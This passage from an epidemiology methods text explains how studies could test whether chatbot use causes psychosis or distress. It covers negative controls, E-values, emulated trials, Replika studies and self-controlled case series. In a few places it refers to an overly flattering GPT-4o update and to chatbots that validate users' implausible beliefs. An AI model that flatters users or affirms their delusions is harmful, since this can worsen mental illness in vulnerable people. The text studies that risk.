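Heavy use of a search engine shares more of those reasons, since people in a first psychotic episode often look up their beliefs online. But it may violate the other condition, because reading conspiracy websites all night could also worsen a delusion, and search engines now show AI-written answers. If search and chatbots both doubled the risk, the two ratios would match and researchers might wrongly dismiss both as bias. It would be sensible to use both games and search as controls, and to state beforehand what each result would mean. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, in which only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the bias of the variable it replaced.

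Death before flu season is a useful negative control outcome for studies of flu vaccination, because there is little flu to prevent then. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and older over eight years. Vaccinated people had 0.39 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people before flu season and 0.56 times the risk during it. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated, and this bias was large enough to explain the entire apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for diagnosis codes moved the estimates further from 1 in every period, so the recorded diagnoses did not capture what made the groups different.

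Researchers could count each person's emergency visits for mental illness in the year before they first used a chatbot. Suppose people who later became heavy users had 6 visits per 1,000 people in that year, and those who became light users had 3. Chatbots cannot have caused the earlier visits, so the groups must have differed beforehand. Equal rates would be some evidence against a long-standing difference, such as chronic illness, but little evidence against a prodrome that began only a month before first use and had not yet led to a visit.

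Other outcomes can be more obviously unsuitable as negative controls. Appendicitis would probably be equally common among heavy users and other people, but it has so little to do with a prodrome that this result would not be reassuring. Car accidents may be more common among heavy users, but chatbots could contribute to those by keeping people awake. Even a well-chosen control may mislead, since *Negative controls* warns that measurement error can also create a false association and that biases in opposite directions can cancel out. If the outcome is rare, the estimate can also be too imprecise to be useful.

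### How strong a confounder would have to be

Researchers can also calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit that holds for any confounder, or any combination of them. Suppose a confounder is at most *A* times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, and raises the risk of the outcome at most *B* times. If the exposure has no effect, the confounder can produce a risk ratio no larger than

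*A* × *B* / (*A* + *B* − 1).

The *E-value* is the strength at which *A* and *B*, if equal, could just explain the observed risk ratio (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2.8, the E-value is 2.8 + √(2.8 × 1.8), or about 5.0. To fully explain the association, a confounder could be about five times as common among heavy users and make a crisis about five times as likely. If it were only three times as common among heavy users, it would have to make a crisis 28 times as likely.

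Few ordinary risk factors are strong enough to explain away an association with an E-value of 5, but the prodrome in the hypothetical population is. It is 5.6 times as common among heavy users as among other people (7.5% versus 1.3%), and it makes a crisis 50 times as likely. With the percentages from Buck and Maheux's survey, it would be only 2.5 times as common among heavy users, and it could not fully explain a risk ratio of 2.8 however much it raised the risk of a crisis. Measuring how common prodromes are among heavy users would therefore make the calculation much more useful.

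A weaker confounder could explain away the association in the American depression survey. An odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common, so *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio if at least 15% of people have the outcome. About a quarter of Perlis and colleagues' respondents had at least moderate depression, so the survey's odds ratio of 1.29 becomes a risk ratio of about 1.14, with an E-value of 1.5. Loneliness could plausibly be 1.5 times as common among daily AI users and multiply the risk of depression by at least 1.5.

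The E-value cannot show whether a confounder exists, and it doesn't cover selection bias or errors in measuring chatbot use. A high value also gives little protection against reverse causation, because an early illness can predict its own diagnosis far more strongly than any ordinary risk factor does. In Øland and colleagues' simulation, the ratio of 3.1 has an E-value of 5.6, although the ointment had no effect.

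## Matched cohorts and emulated trials

In *target trial emulation*, researchers who cannot randomize people write the protocol of the randomized trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as possible using data on people who chose their own exposure. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out the framework. It helps researchers avoid design mistakes, but it cannot remove confounding by unmeasured factors, such as a prodrome.

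### How an emulation works

The protocol states who is eligible, which exposures the study compares, how people end up in each exposure group, when follow-up starts and ends, what the outcome is, and how to analyze it. The data must contain every variable the protocol needs.

Researchers then select the eligible people, usually leaving out anyone who already has the exposure. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) use hormone therapy to show why in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*. In an observational study, women already taking hormones seemed to have less heart disease than women who weren't, but a randomized trial later found the opposite. Women who had developed heart disease soon after starting hormones were less likely to be in the observational study, so the remaining users looked healthier. When Hernán's team reanalyzed the observational data,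 comparing women just starting hormones with women who weren't, they found an increased risk similar to the trial's. A study of long-standing chatbot users could likewise miss people who became ill in their first weeks and stopped using the chatbot.

In a trial, researchers confirm that someone is eligible, assign them to a group and start following them at almost the same moment. An emulation has to align these steps too. Suppose researchers define heavy users as people who average two hours a day with a chatbot over their first three months, and count psychiatric admissions from the first day. Someone who enters a hospital in the second week and stops using the chatbot will count as a light user. Counting these early admissions among light users makes heavy use look safer than it is. Epidemiologists use the term *immortal time* for a period when members of a group cannot have the outcome.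 Hansford and colleagues cite a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, suggesting a large benefit. An analysis without it gave 1.12, which was compatible with the result of a randomized trial.

Researchers could avoid the problem by starting follow-up after the three months, but they would then miss the early admissions. They can instead enter a copy of each person in both groups on the first day and stop following a copy once the person's behavior no longer fits its group. They then give extra weight to the remaining copies of similar people. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70% of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one design mistake of this general kind.

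Next, researchers group people by what they did and adjust for baseline differences. Many use a *propensity score*, the probability that a person with given characteristics has the exposure. They can match exposed and unexposed people with similar scores, or weight each person by 1 divided by the probability of their actual exposure status.

Weighting removes the false association in the earlier example of 100,000 people, where bad sleepers were more likely both to use chatbots heavily and to become psychotic. Half of the bad sleepers were heavy users, so each of those 5,000 people counts as two. A tenth of the others were heavy users, so each of those 9,000 counts as ten. The weighted group of heavy users then contains 10,000 bad sleepers and 90,000 others, the same as the whole population. It has 190 episodes, or 1.9 per 1,000. Weighting the people who weren't heavy users in the same way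 also gives 1.9 per 1,000, so the difference in risk is zero.

Finally, researchers compare outcomes as they would in a trial, for example by taking the difference in one-year risk between everyone who started one exposure and everyone who started the other.

### When the result is a causal effect

The weighted comparison gives the right answer only under three assumptions. *Exchangeability* means that, after adjustment, the two groups would have had the same risk given the same exposure. It held in the example because sleep was the only confounder and the researchers had measured it. If they hadn't asked about sleep, they couldn't have used weighting to correct for it.

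*Positivity* means that every type of person has some chance of each exposure. If everyone with severe insomnia used a chatbot at night, there would be no unexposed insomniacs to compare them with. *Consistency* means that the exposure is defined specifically enough that a person who had it has the same outcome they would have had if researchers had assigned it to them. "Heavy chatbot use" is too vague because it doesn't specify which kind of use the trial would assign.

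Emulations of drug trials have a reasonable record. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 emulated results with those of the actual trials. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely followed the trial's design. Agreement tended to be worse when the treatment took time to work or the outcome was poorly recorded. Both problems could easily arise in studies of chatbots and psychosis. Wang and colleagues also excluded behavioral interventions, partly because these are hard to standardize and measure, so their results may overstate how well emulation would work for chatbot use.

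### An emulated trial of AI use and depression

Perlis's team had linked daily AI use to depression in an earlier survey. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) then used three waves of a US survey, conducted between June 2024 and January 2025, to emulate a trial. Of 19,099 adults at baseline, 2,862 (15.0%) used generative AI several times a week or more. The comparison group used it less often or not at all. Only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for follow-up.

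After weighting, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than the comparison group on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The effect was also not significant under other definitions of the outcome. Perlis and colleagues concluded that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most US adults.

If the assumptions hold, the interval rules out an average increase of more than about 0.6 points. In the earlier survey, daily users scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used AI. The two studies defined frequent use differently, but the new result makes it more likely that confounding or reverse causation produced much of the earlier association. The researchers say they cannot rule out "substantial effects in a very small subset of individuals," according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*.

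That subset may not have to be very small. Suppose AI use raises the score of one frequent user in 20 by 10 points, enough to take someone from no symptoms to moderate depression, and doesn't affect the other 19. The average rises by 0.5 points, which is inside the confidence interval. The team used causal forests, a machine-learning method, to search for combinations of baseline characteristics associated with a larger or smaller effect, and found no significant variation (*p* = 0.81). But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them were in the analysis. The method could easily miss a small vulnerable group among them, especially if the survey had not asked about whatever made its members vulnerable.

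The loss of 84% of participants could also hide harm. Suppose frequent use raises the share of people with depression from 20% to 30%, and depressed people are half as likely as others to return. Among those who return, the shares are 11% and 18%, so the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to under seven. The difference could disappear if depressed frequent users were especially unlikely to return. Weighting can correct for this only if the survey measured the reasons people dropped out.

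Even a perfect trial with this outcome would reveal little about delusions, because the PHQ-9 has no questions about them. A man who is elated because he thinks he has transformed mathematics might score lower than before. Using a psychiatric diagnosis instead would not have helped, because at the incidence that Jongsma and colleagues estimated, we would expect fewer than one first psychotic episode among 3,109 adults in a year.

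The study also measured exposure by frequency of use rather than by the model's behavior, so someone who asked for recipes every day counted as a frequent user, but someone who discussed a conspiracy every Sunday night did not. The last survey wave ended three months before OpenAI released its overly flattering GPT-4o update, so the result cannot show how that version affected users.

### Replika users on Reddit

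In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower exposure, the companion app Replika. They identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on the app's main Reddit forum, and collected everything each person posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum. One comparison group came from forums about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a second from forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and a third from general forums about films and cute animals. The team gave members of the third group a made-up starting date.

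The team calculated propensity scores from people's earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, then grouped users with similar scores into strata. After they discarded extreme scores and strata with too few people, 1,984 Replika users remained. These exclusions help with positivity, but the results may not apply to the Replika users who were least like anyone in the comparison groups.

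The team then used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in one group with the change in another:

effect = (Replika users after − Replika users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

If the share of lonely posts rises from 3% to 5% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% in the comparison group, the estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. Any fixed difference between the groups cancels out, even if nobody measured it. The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that Replika users would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group if they had not used Replika.

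The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. The first five rows show effects on the share of posts that software classified as showing signs of a problem, and the last row shows the effect on the share of words about other people and relationships.

| | Compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with general Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
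| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Interpersonal words | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the results as mixed. They think the greater focus on relationships may be beneficial, as may the increased expression of grief, which might help people process it. In 18 interviews, companion users described feeling comforted and also withdrawing from other people. One had rehearsed a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with a friend, and another no longer saw the need for friends.

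The increases in distress are consistent across the comparison groups, but the parallel-trends assumption is hard to believe here. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, interviewees often reported turning to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A man whose girlfriend leaves him in March may install Replika in April and write lonely posts all summer, but he might have written them anyway. The breakup isn't a fixed difference between users and the comparison group, so comparing their changes over time doesn't cancel it out. The team checked the assumption by looking at smoothed graphs of the previous year and saw no systematic divergence. However, smoothing could hide a sudden change in the last few weeks, and such a change would barely affect the yearly average used for matching.

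The starting date is also uncertain, because people may use Replika for months before they post about it. Some may have first posted because something had gone wrong. Yuan and colleagues mention users' distress after Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play.

Inferring people's mental states from their posts adds another problem. The team trained software to recognize suicidal thoughts from word patterns in a Reddit forum for suicidal people, and its classifiers were right about 90% of the time in tests. The error rate of about 10% is several times larger than the effects in the table. Suppose the software wrongly flags 5% of posts about films and 15% of posts about relationships. A user who moves a tenth of their posts from films to relationships will have one percentage point more flagged posts without being any more suicidal. Replika users probably changed topics, because they had just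 begun posting in forums about an artificial companion. Yuan and colleagues warn that their measures are not diagnostic and that the study cannot establish causality.

### What a second survey adds

Surveying chatbot users twice lets researchers compare people who began with the same level of well-being. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbot characters. They surveyed 1,182 adults and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured well-being with six statements on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness.

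Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots more intensively at the start did not have clearly lower well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use (standardized coefficient −0.03, *p* = 0.51). They did find an indirect association. Intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who used chatbots intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being at that time, by 0.08 standard deviations for each standard deviation of additional use. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for part of the association.

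The surveys measured cause before effect only for the first part of that chain. A woman whose marriage ended halfway through the year might have turned to Character.AI because she was unhappy, and the second survey would record both her unhappiness and her heavy use. Time with other people was measured only once, so the data cannot show whether chatbots displaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to chatbots. In a sensitivity analysis, the researchers replaced later use with various mixtures of earlier and later use. The association stayed negative but weakened as the share of earlier use grew. This would be expected if part of the association came from unhappy people turning to chatbots, though it could also mean that recent use matters more.

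Attrition was a problem here too, mainly because many participants had left the platform that recruited them. The heaviest users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the measured differences, but nobody knows how the missing heavy users were doing.

More frequent surveys give researchers more chances to see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year, surveying them four times according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot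 use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. Both directions are plausible, and the study is weak evidence for choosing between them because its results depended on which measure was used.

### A protocol for first-episode psychosis

None of these studies compared one kind of model behavior with another. The *active-comparator, new-user design* from drug research would be useful here. It compares people starting one drug with people starting another for the same condition. In psychiatry, *Risk of major adverse cardiovascular events with aripiprazole* used health records to emulate a five-year trial that assigned patients to start one of four antipsychotics. All the patients were ill enough for a doctor to prescribe an antipsychotic, so the groups were more alike than patients with and without a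 prescription would have been.

A chatbot version could compare new users of a validating model with new users of a model that questions implausible beliefs. One possible protocol is:

| | Target trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 18 to 35, no history of psychosis, no chatbot use in the past six months | Same criteria, checked against medical records and account histories |
| Exposures | Starting the validating model or the questioning model | Same models, after testers have confirmed the difference with a fixed set of prompts |
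| Assignment | Random | Each person's own choice, with weights for age, sex, earlier diagnoses, drug use, sleep and reason for starting |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | Day of first conversation |
| Outcome | First psychotic episode that begins within a year, dated by a clinician who doesn't know the model | Same |
| Comparison | Everyone assigned to each model, including people who stop or switch | Everyone who starts each model, including people who stop or switch |

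The active comparator could remove much of the bias from prodromes. In the hypothetical population with a false risk ratio of 2.8, 7.5% of heavy users were in a prodrome, compared with 1.3% of other people. New users of two chatbots should differ less. If 3% of those who start the validating model and 2.5% of those who start the other are in a prodrome, the same risks give a false ratio of only 1.1. The bias would be larger if people with early grandiose ideas sought out the model known for agreeing. Weighting for sleep and reason for starting would help only if people reported both before their first conversation.

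This comparison can't show whether either model is safer than no chatbot. If both doubled the risk of psychosis, the estimated difference between them would be zero. The comparison also defines exposure as the model someone starts with, not how much validation they then receive. Validation changes from one message to the next, so studying it requires the methods for conversation logs.

At the incidence Jongsma and colleagues report, researchers would need about 295,000 new users of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in risk, or about 88,000 of each for the same chance of detecting a doubling. Incidence is higher in young adults, which would reduce these numbers somewhat.

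Finding that many new users may be hard, because few 22-year-olds have gone six months without a chatbot. The researchers could instead enroll people who are new to both models but have used other chatbots. But some of the most susceptible people would already have become ill and so be ineligible, as in the hormone study, which could make the estimate too low.

The other obstacle is that medical records normally show when a patient starts an antipsychotic, but not which chatbot they opened on which day. Researchers would have to get the chatbot data from the company or the user and link it to the person's medical history.

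## Comparing each person with themselves at other times

Researchers can adjust only for confounders they have measured, and they rarely have good measurements of a person's genes, childhood or temperament. *Self-controlled designs* account for these by comparing each person's exposed time with their own unexposed time. A man has the same genes in a month when he talks to a chatbot every night as in a month when he doesn't, so his genes can't explain why he was hospitalized in the first month and not the second.

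Farrington described the *self-controlled case series* in *Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation* (1995). This design compares how often an event happens in exposed and unexposed time. The *case-crossover design*, which the epidemiologist Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991, compares how common the exposure was just before the event with how common it was earlier. Both designs use only people who had the event.

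The case series method grew out of research on whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine could cause meningitis. *The self-controlled case series method* (Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues, 2005) explains that researchers had records of the children who fell ill, but didn't know exactly which population the hospitals served. That made it hard to calculate rates or choose controls, so they studied only the ill children. They confirmed a link between meningitis and one strain of mumps virus in the vaccine, and Britain changed the vaccine. Hospitals are in a similar position with chatbots, since they know who had a psychiatric admission but not how many people in the area use chatbots heavily.

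### Why fixed traits cancel out

Suppose 100 people each have one psychiatric admission during a 360-day observation period, and each uses a chatbot heavily on 60 of those days. Thirty admissions fall on heavy-use days and 70 on other days. The rate ratio is

(30 / 60) / (70 / 300) = 2.1.

To see why fixed traits don't affect this ratio, let *λ* be a person's expected number of admissions per unexposed day. Genes, childhood trauma and a long-standing diagnosis can all make *λ* higher. Let *ρ* be the rate ratio, *x* the number of exposed days and *u* the number of unexposed days. The expected number of admissions over the whole period is

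*M* = *λu* + *λρx*.

The method assumes a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a given rate. The probability of exactly one admission is then *M* × exp(−*M*), and the probability of one on an exposed day and none on an unexposed day is *λρx* × exp(−*M*). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the admission fell on an exposed day, given that the person had exactly one:

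*λρx* / (*λu* + *λρx*) = *ρx* / (*u* + *ρx*).

The *λ* cancels out, so if two people each have an admission, the chance that it falls on an exposed day is the same for both, even if one was ten times as likely as the other to have an admission. *ConvSCCS* (2017) gives the general version, for people with several events and rates that vary continuously. It divides the rate at the moment of each event by the person's total expected number of events.

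With 60 exposed and 300 unexposed days, the probability is 60*ρ* / (300 + 60*ρ*). If heavy use had no effect, *ρ* would be 1 and about 17 of the 100 admissions would fall on heavy-use days. The likelihood of the actual result is proportional to

[60*ρ* / (300 + 60*ρ*)]³⁰ × [300 / (300 + 60*ρ*)]⁷⁰.

This is largest when the probability is 0.30, which gives *ρ* = 2.1, the same as the simple calculation. The 95% confidence interval for *ρ* is 1.4 to 3.3.

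Fixed traits can still change the size of the effect. If heavy use triples the rate of admission in people with bipolar disorder and has no effect on others, the overall ratio will depend on how many of the 100 have bipolar disorder. Researchers can estimate a separate ratio for each group if they have enough cases.

The design needs far fewer records than a cohort study because it doesn't require data on the hundreds of thousands of users who stayed well. With 60 exposed days out of 360, about 90 admissions would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, and about 290 would give the same chance of detecting a 50% increase.

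But the ratio does not give anyone's absolute risk, and it cannot distinguish extra admissions from ones that would have happened later anyway. If heavy use merely brought 13 admissions forward from later in the year, the number on heavy-use days would rise from the expected 17 to 30. The ratio would still be 2.1, although the same 100 people would have had an admission by the end of the year without the chatbot. Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) write in *Core Concepts* that self-controlled designs have traditionally been seen as answering "why now" rather than "why me."

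### Looking back from the event

In a case-crossover study, researchers might compare each patient's chatbot use in the three days before admission with their use in three days a month earlier. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 24 used a chatbot heavily only just before admission, 12 did so only in the earlier period, and 64 had the same level of use in both periods. The odds ratio is 24 / 12, or 2, and the 64 whose use didn't change don't affect it. Researchers can also use many earlier periods. Bots and colleagues describe a Hong Kong study of the antibiotic clarithromycin and heart attacks that compared the 14 days before each heart attack with 100 other periods of the same length.

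Trends in the exposure can bias this design. If chatbots are spreading quickly, people will be more likely to use one in the later period whether or not they are about to become ill. The *case-time-control design* corrects for this with a group of people who didn't have the event. Suppose that, among 1,000 such people, 100 used a chatbot heavily only in the later period and 50 only in the earlier one. Their odds ratio is 100/50, or 2, which reflects the trend alone. Dividing the patients' odds ratio by 2 then gives 1, meaning no effect. This correction works only if the trend is the same in both groups. Bots and colleagues point out that people who are about to have the event may be sicker and so more likely to have the exposure anyway.

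### A manic episode can produce the same ratio

The self-controlled case series removes the effect of having bipolar disorder, but not the effect of being manic in March. Suppose that each of the 100 people has a 60-day manic episode during the year. Mania keeps them awake and full of plans, so they use a chatbot heavily on those days and no others. It also makes an admission 2.14 times as likely on any given day. The chatbot has no effect. The expected number of admissions on heavy-use days is

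100 × (60 × 2.14) / (300 + 60 × 2.14) = 30.

The other 70 fall on the remaining days, and the ratio is again 2.1. The data are identical to those from a chatbot that doubles the risk.

A manic episode could produce the same result even if it covered only some of the heavy-use days. If it lasted 20 days, all of them among the 60 heavy-use days, it would have to make an admission about 4.4 times as likely. Many manic episodes probably raise the risk by at least that much.

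Researchers can calculate an E-value for these designs, but Bots and colleagues note that it applies only to confounders that vary over time. A ratio of 2.1 gives an E-value of about 3.7, which is little reassurance if mania is the suspected confounder. A negative control, such as all-night gaming, would be more informative. But according to *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, the control must meet the design's assumptions, so gaming would be a poor choice if people give it up after an admission.

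### When an admission changes later chatbot use

The case series requires that an event not affect the person's later exposure, but a psychiatric admission can easily affect it. A ward may take the patient's phone, a relative may delete the app, or the patient may decide never to use a chatbot again, although Ms. A did go back to ChatGPT.

Suppose chatbots have no effect on admissions, and 360 people are each admitted once over 360 days, one person per day. Everyone plans to use a chatbot heavily from day 151 to day 210, but anyone admitted before day 151 gives up chatbots. Those 150 people have no heavy-use days, so they drop out of the comparison. Of the other 210, 60 are admitted on heavy-use days and 150 are admitted later. The ratio of the admission rate on heavy-use days to the rate on other days is (60 / 60) / (150 / 300), or 2, entirely because the people admitted early stopped using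 chatbots.

A hospital stay can also interrupt heavy use. If a man enters a hospital on the tenth day of what would have been 60 days of heavy use, his chat history will show only ten exposed days, which makes the rate on exposed days look too high. It would be better to count a fixed number of days from the start of heavy use as exposed, whatever he does afterward, as researchers do after an injection in vaccine studies.

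If people might give up an exposure after an event, researchers can begin observation when the exposure begins and compare the first weeks with later ones. They can also use a version of the method designed for exposures that depend on earlier events. In *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies*, Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington (2026) reanalyzed 174 Italian cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of muscle weakness. Only one patient had a flu vaccination after falling ill, so the illness had evidently put people off vaccination or led doctors to advise against it. The standard method gave a rate ratio of 8.0 for the second week after vaccination, and the specialized version gave 5.8.

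The event must not end the observation period either. Death always does, and so does deleting an account if the researchers rely on the chatbot company's data. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* checks for this with a simple plot of the time from each event to the end of observation, for patients whose observation ended early. For most outcomes, the plot spikes near zero because many of the events were fatal. A similar spike after psychiatric admissions would suggest that patients were deleting their accounts. For suicides, a case-crossover study is often easier because it can be done with data from before the event alone.

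One admission can also make another more likely, which breaks the assumption that events are independent. Researchers can then count only each person's first admission, as long as fewer than about 10% of the whole population are admitted during the study. In Whitaker and colleagues' 2005 tutorial, one child accounted for five of 44 hospital admissions for a bleeding disorder. Counting only first admissions raised the rate ratio for the third and fourth weeks after MMR vaccination from 6.0 to 7.2.

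Whitaker and colleagues warn against haphazardly assembled cases, because researchers have to find events and exposures independently of each other. The Human Line Project's accounts don't meet this requirement and would be unusable, because nearly all the events in them would fall in exposed time. The same problem applies to the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose notes linked their psychosis to a chatbot. A usable study would include every psychiatric admission in a region and only then look up each patient's chatbot use.

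### Slowly built beliefs, daily users and time trends

Self-controlled designs work best for an intermittent exposure with an immediate, temporary effect on an abrupt outcome, according to Maclure and Mittleman (2000). A manic crisis the morning after a night of chatting fits that description, but a man's gradual conviction that he has transformed mathematics does not, because the belief can outlast the conversations that produced it.

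If the harm is delayed, the design can even make a dangerous exposure look protective. Suppose 60 days of heavy use have no effect at first, but triple the rate of admission over the following 60 days. For every 60 admissions on heavy-use days, there would be 180 in the next 60 days and 240 in the remaining 240 days. The ratio of the daily admission rate on heavy-use days to the rate on all other days would be (60 / 60) / (420 / 300), or about 0.7.

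Researchers can avoid this by treating the days after heavy use as a separate period. Whitaker and colleagues' tutorial describes a study of antidepressants and hip fractures with five periods: the first two weeks of treatment, the next four weeks, the rest of treatment, and two three-month periods after treatment ended. Nobody knows how long such periods should be for chatbots. Trying many lengths and reporting the one with the highest ratio would produce false alarms, so researchers should choose the periods before they see the results.

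People who use chatbots heavily every day cannot contribute to these studies. If *w* is the share of a person's observation time that is exposed, the information they add is roughly proportional to *w*(1 − *w*), as *PAC-Causal Learnability* (2025) shows. This product is 0.14 for someone exposed on 60 of 360 days, 0.03 for someone exposed on 350, and zero for someone exposed on all of them or none. The results therefore describe people whose use is intermittent, who may differ from people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

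Changes over time can also bias a comparison within one person. Whitaker and colleagues' tutorial uses the records of ten children in Oxford who developed viral meningitis in their second year of life. Five fell ill between 15 and 35 days after an MMR vaccination. Without adjustment for age, the rate ratio is about 20. But nine of the ten fell ill before they were 18 months old, and most of the children were also vaccinated before that age. Dividing the year into two age groups lowers the ratio to 12.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 48.3.

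In studies of adults' chatbot use, calendar time matters more than age. Chatbot use has grown, and psychiatric admissions may vary with the seasons. If both rise over the same year, more admissions will fall on heavy-use days even if the two are unrelated. To account for this, researchers can estimate a separate baseline admission rate for each month. Data from patients who never used a chatbot help with this estimate because they show how admissions changed without chatbot use.

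### Methylphenidate and suicide attempts in Hong Kong

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and people with ADHD have a raised risk of attempting suicide whether or not they take it. *Association of Risk of Suicide Attempts With Methylphenidate Treatment* (Man, Coghill and colleagues, 2017) used a self-controlled case series to separate any effect of the drug from this existing risk. The researchers searched Hong Kong's electronic medical records for people aged 6 to 25 who had taken methylphenidate between 2001 and 2015. Of 25,629 patients, 154 had a first recorded suicide attempt during the study, and about 72% of those 154 were male. During treatment, there were 9.27 attempts per 10,000 patient-years.

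The table compares the rate of attempts in each period with the same patients' rate at other times when they were not taking the drug.

| Period | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before treatment | 6.55 | 3.37 to 12.72 |
| First 90 days of treatment | 3.91 | 1.62 to 9.42 |
| Later treatment | 1.35 | 0.77 to 2.38 |

Man and colleagues found that patients attempted suicide at almost four times the baseline rate in the first 90 days of methylphenidate treatment, but at an even higher rate in the 90 days before treatment, when the drug could not have had any effect. Looking only at the treatment period could therefore have suggested that the drug raised the risk. They suggest that emerging psychiatric symptoms led patients to see a doctor, who then prescribed the drug. The ratio of the rate in the first 90 days of treatment to the rate in the 90 days before it was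 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 2.35), and they concluded that the results do not support a causal link.

That interval is wide enough to include a doubling of the risk. The comparison also assumes that patients would have stayed at the same risk for another 90 days without the drug. If the crisis that led them to see a doctor would have passed by then anyway, the rate could fall even if the treatment did some harm.

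*Methylphenidate and the risk of psychotic disorders and hallucinations* used the same database and design to study psychosis. Of 20,586 patients aged 6 to 19, 103 had a first psychotic event. The rate was about the same on methylphenidate as off it (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.97), but 4.64 times as high in the period just before treatment (2.17 to 9.92). A study of chatbots could easily find the same pattern, because emerging symptoms can lead someone to a chatbot as well as to a doctor. A rise in admissions in the weeks before heavy use began would be strong evidence that the illness came first in at least some patients.

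### What a pre-exposure window can repair

The 90 days before treatment are a *pre-exposure window*, which researchers analyze separately from the rest of the unexposed time. A rise in events during this window, as in Hong Kong, suggests that early symptoms lead to the exposure, while a dip suggests that people put off the exposure after an event. In British data on MMR vaccination and childhood convulsions, the rate of convulsions in the week before vaccination was only about a twentieth of normal, presumably because parents and doctors postponed the injection after a recent convulsion.

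Researchers have often included a pre-exposure window to correct for such delays, but this can create bias where there was none. Whitaker, Weldeselassie and Farrington give an example with a 100-day observation period, a 10-day exposed period and an exposure that has no effect. Anyone who has an event in the ten days before their planned exposure postpones the exposure. If they postpone it by ten days, the standard method correctly gives a ratio of 1, and adding a ten-day window lowers the ratio to 0.89. If they postpone it until after the study ends, the standard method gives 1.125, and adding the window corrects this to 1. The window helps only if the event cancels the exposure or delays it beyond the end of the study.

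Including a window made little difference in the convulsion data. The rate ratio for the second week after vaccination was 3.25 without a window and 3.11 with a seven-day one. Whitaker and colleagues recommend using these windows sparingly, mainly to check whether a result changes, and lengthening observation periods to reduce the bias. Both recommendations make sense for chatbot studies, because an admission might delay one patient's heavy use by a week and end another's permanently.

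Excluding a window of time before the exposure cannot remove the effect of an illness that continues after the exposure starts. Suppose a woman becomes manic on March 1, starts talking to a chatbot all night on March 15 and enters a hospital on March 30. A two-week window excludes March 1 to 14 from the unexposed time. Her admission still counts as exposed, although the mania may have led to it even without the chatbot.

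Comparing the exposed period with the window, as Man and colleagues did, doesn't solve this either. If her risk of admission was three times its usual level in the first half of March and would have risen to six times its usual level in the second half anyway, the ratio would be 2 even if the chatbot had no effect. This bias may be worse for chatbots than for methylphenidate. Patients who start the drug have just seen a doctor and may be getting other help, whereas someone who opens a chatbot at 3 a.m. may have nobody watching as the episode gets worse.

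### Pairing people exposed at different times

*The Symmetric Pair Matching Design* (Denz, Saatkamp and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to remove time trends without modeling them. It pairs two people who had the same exposure on different dates, so that each serves as the other's control.

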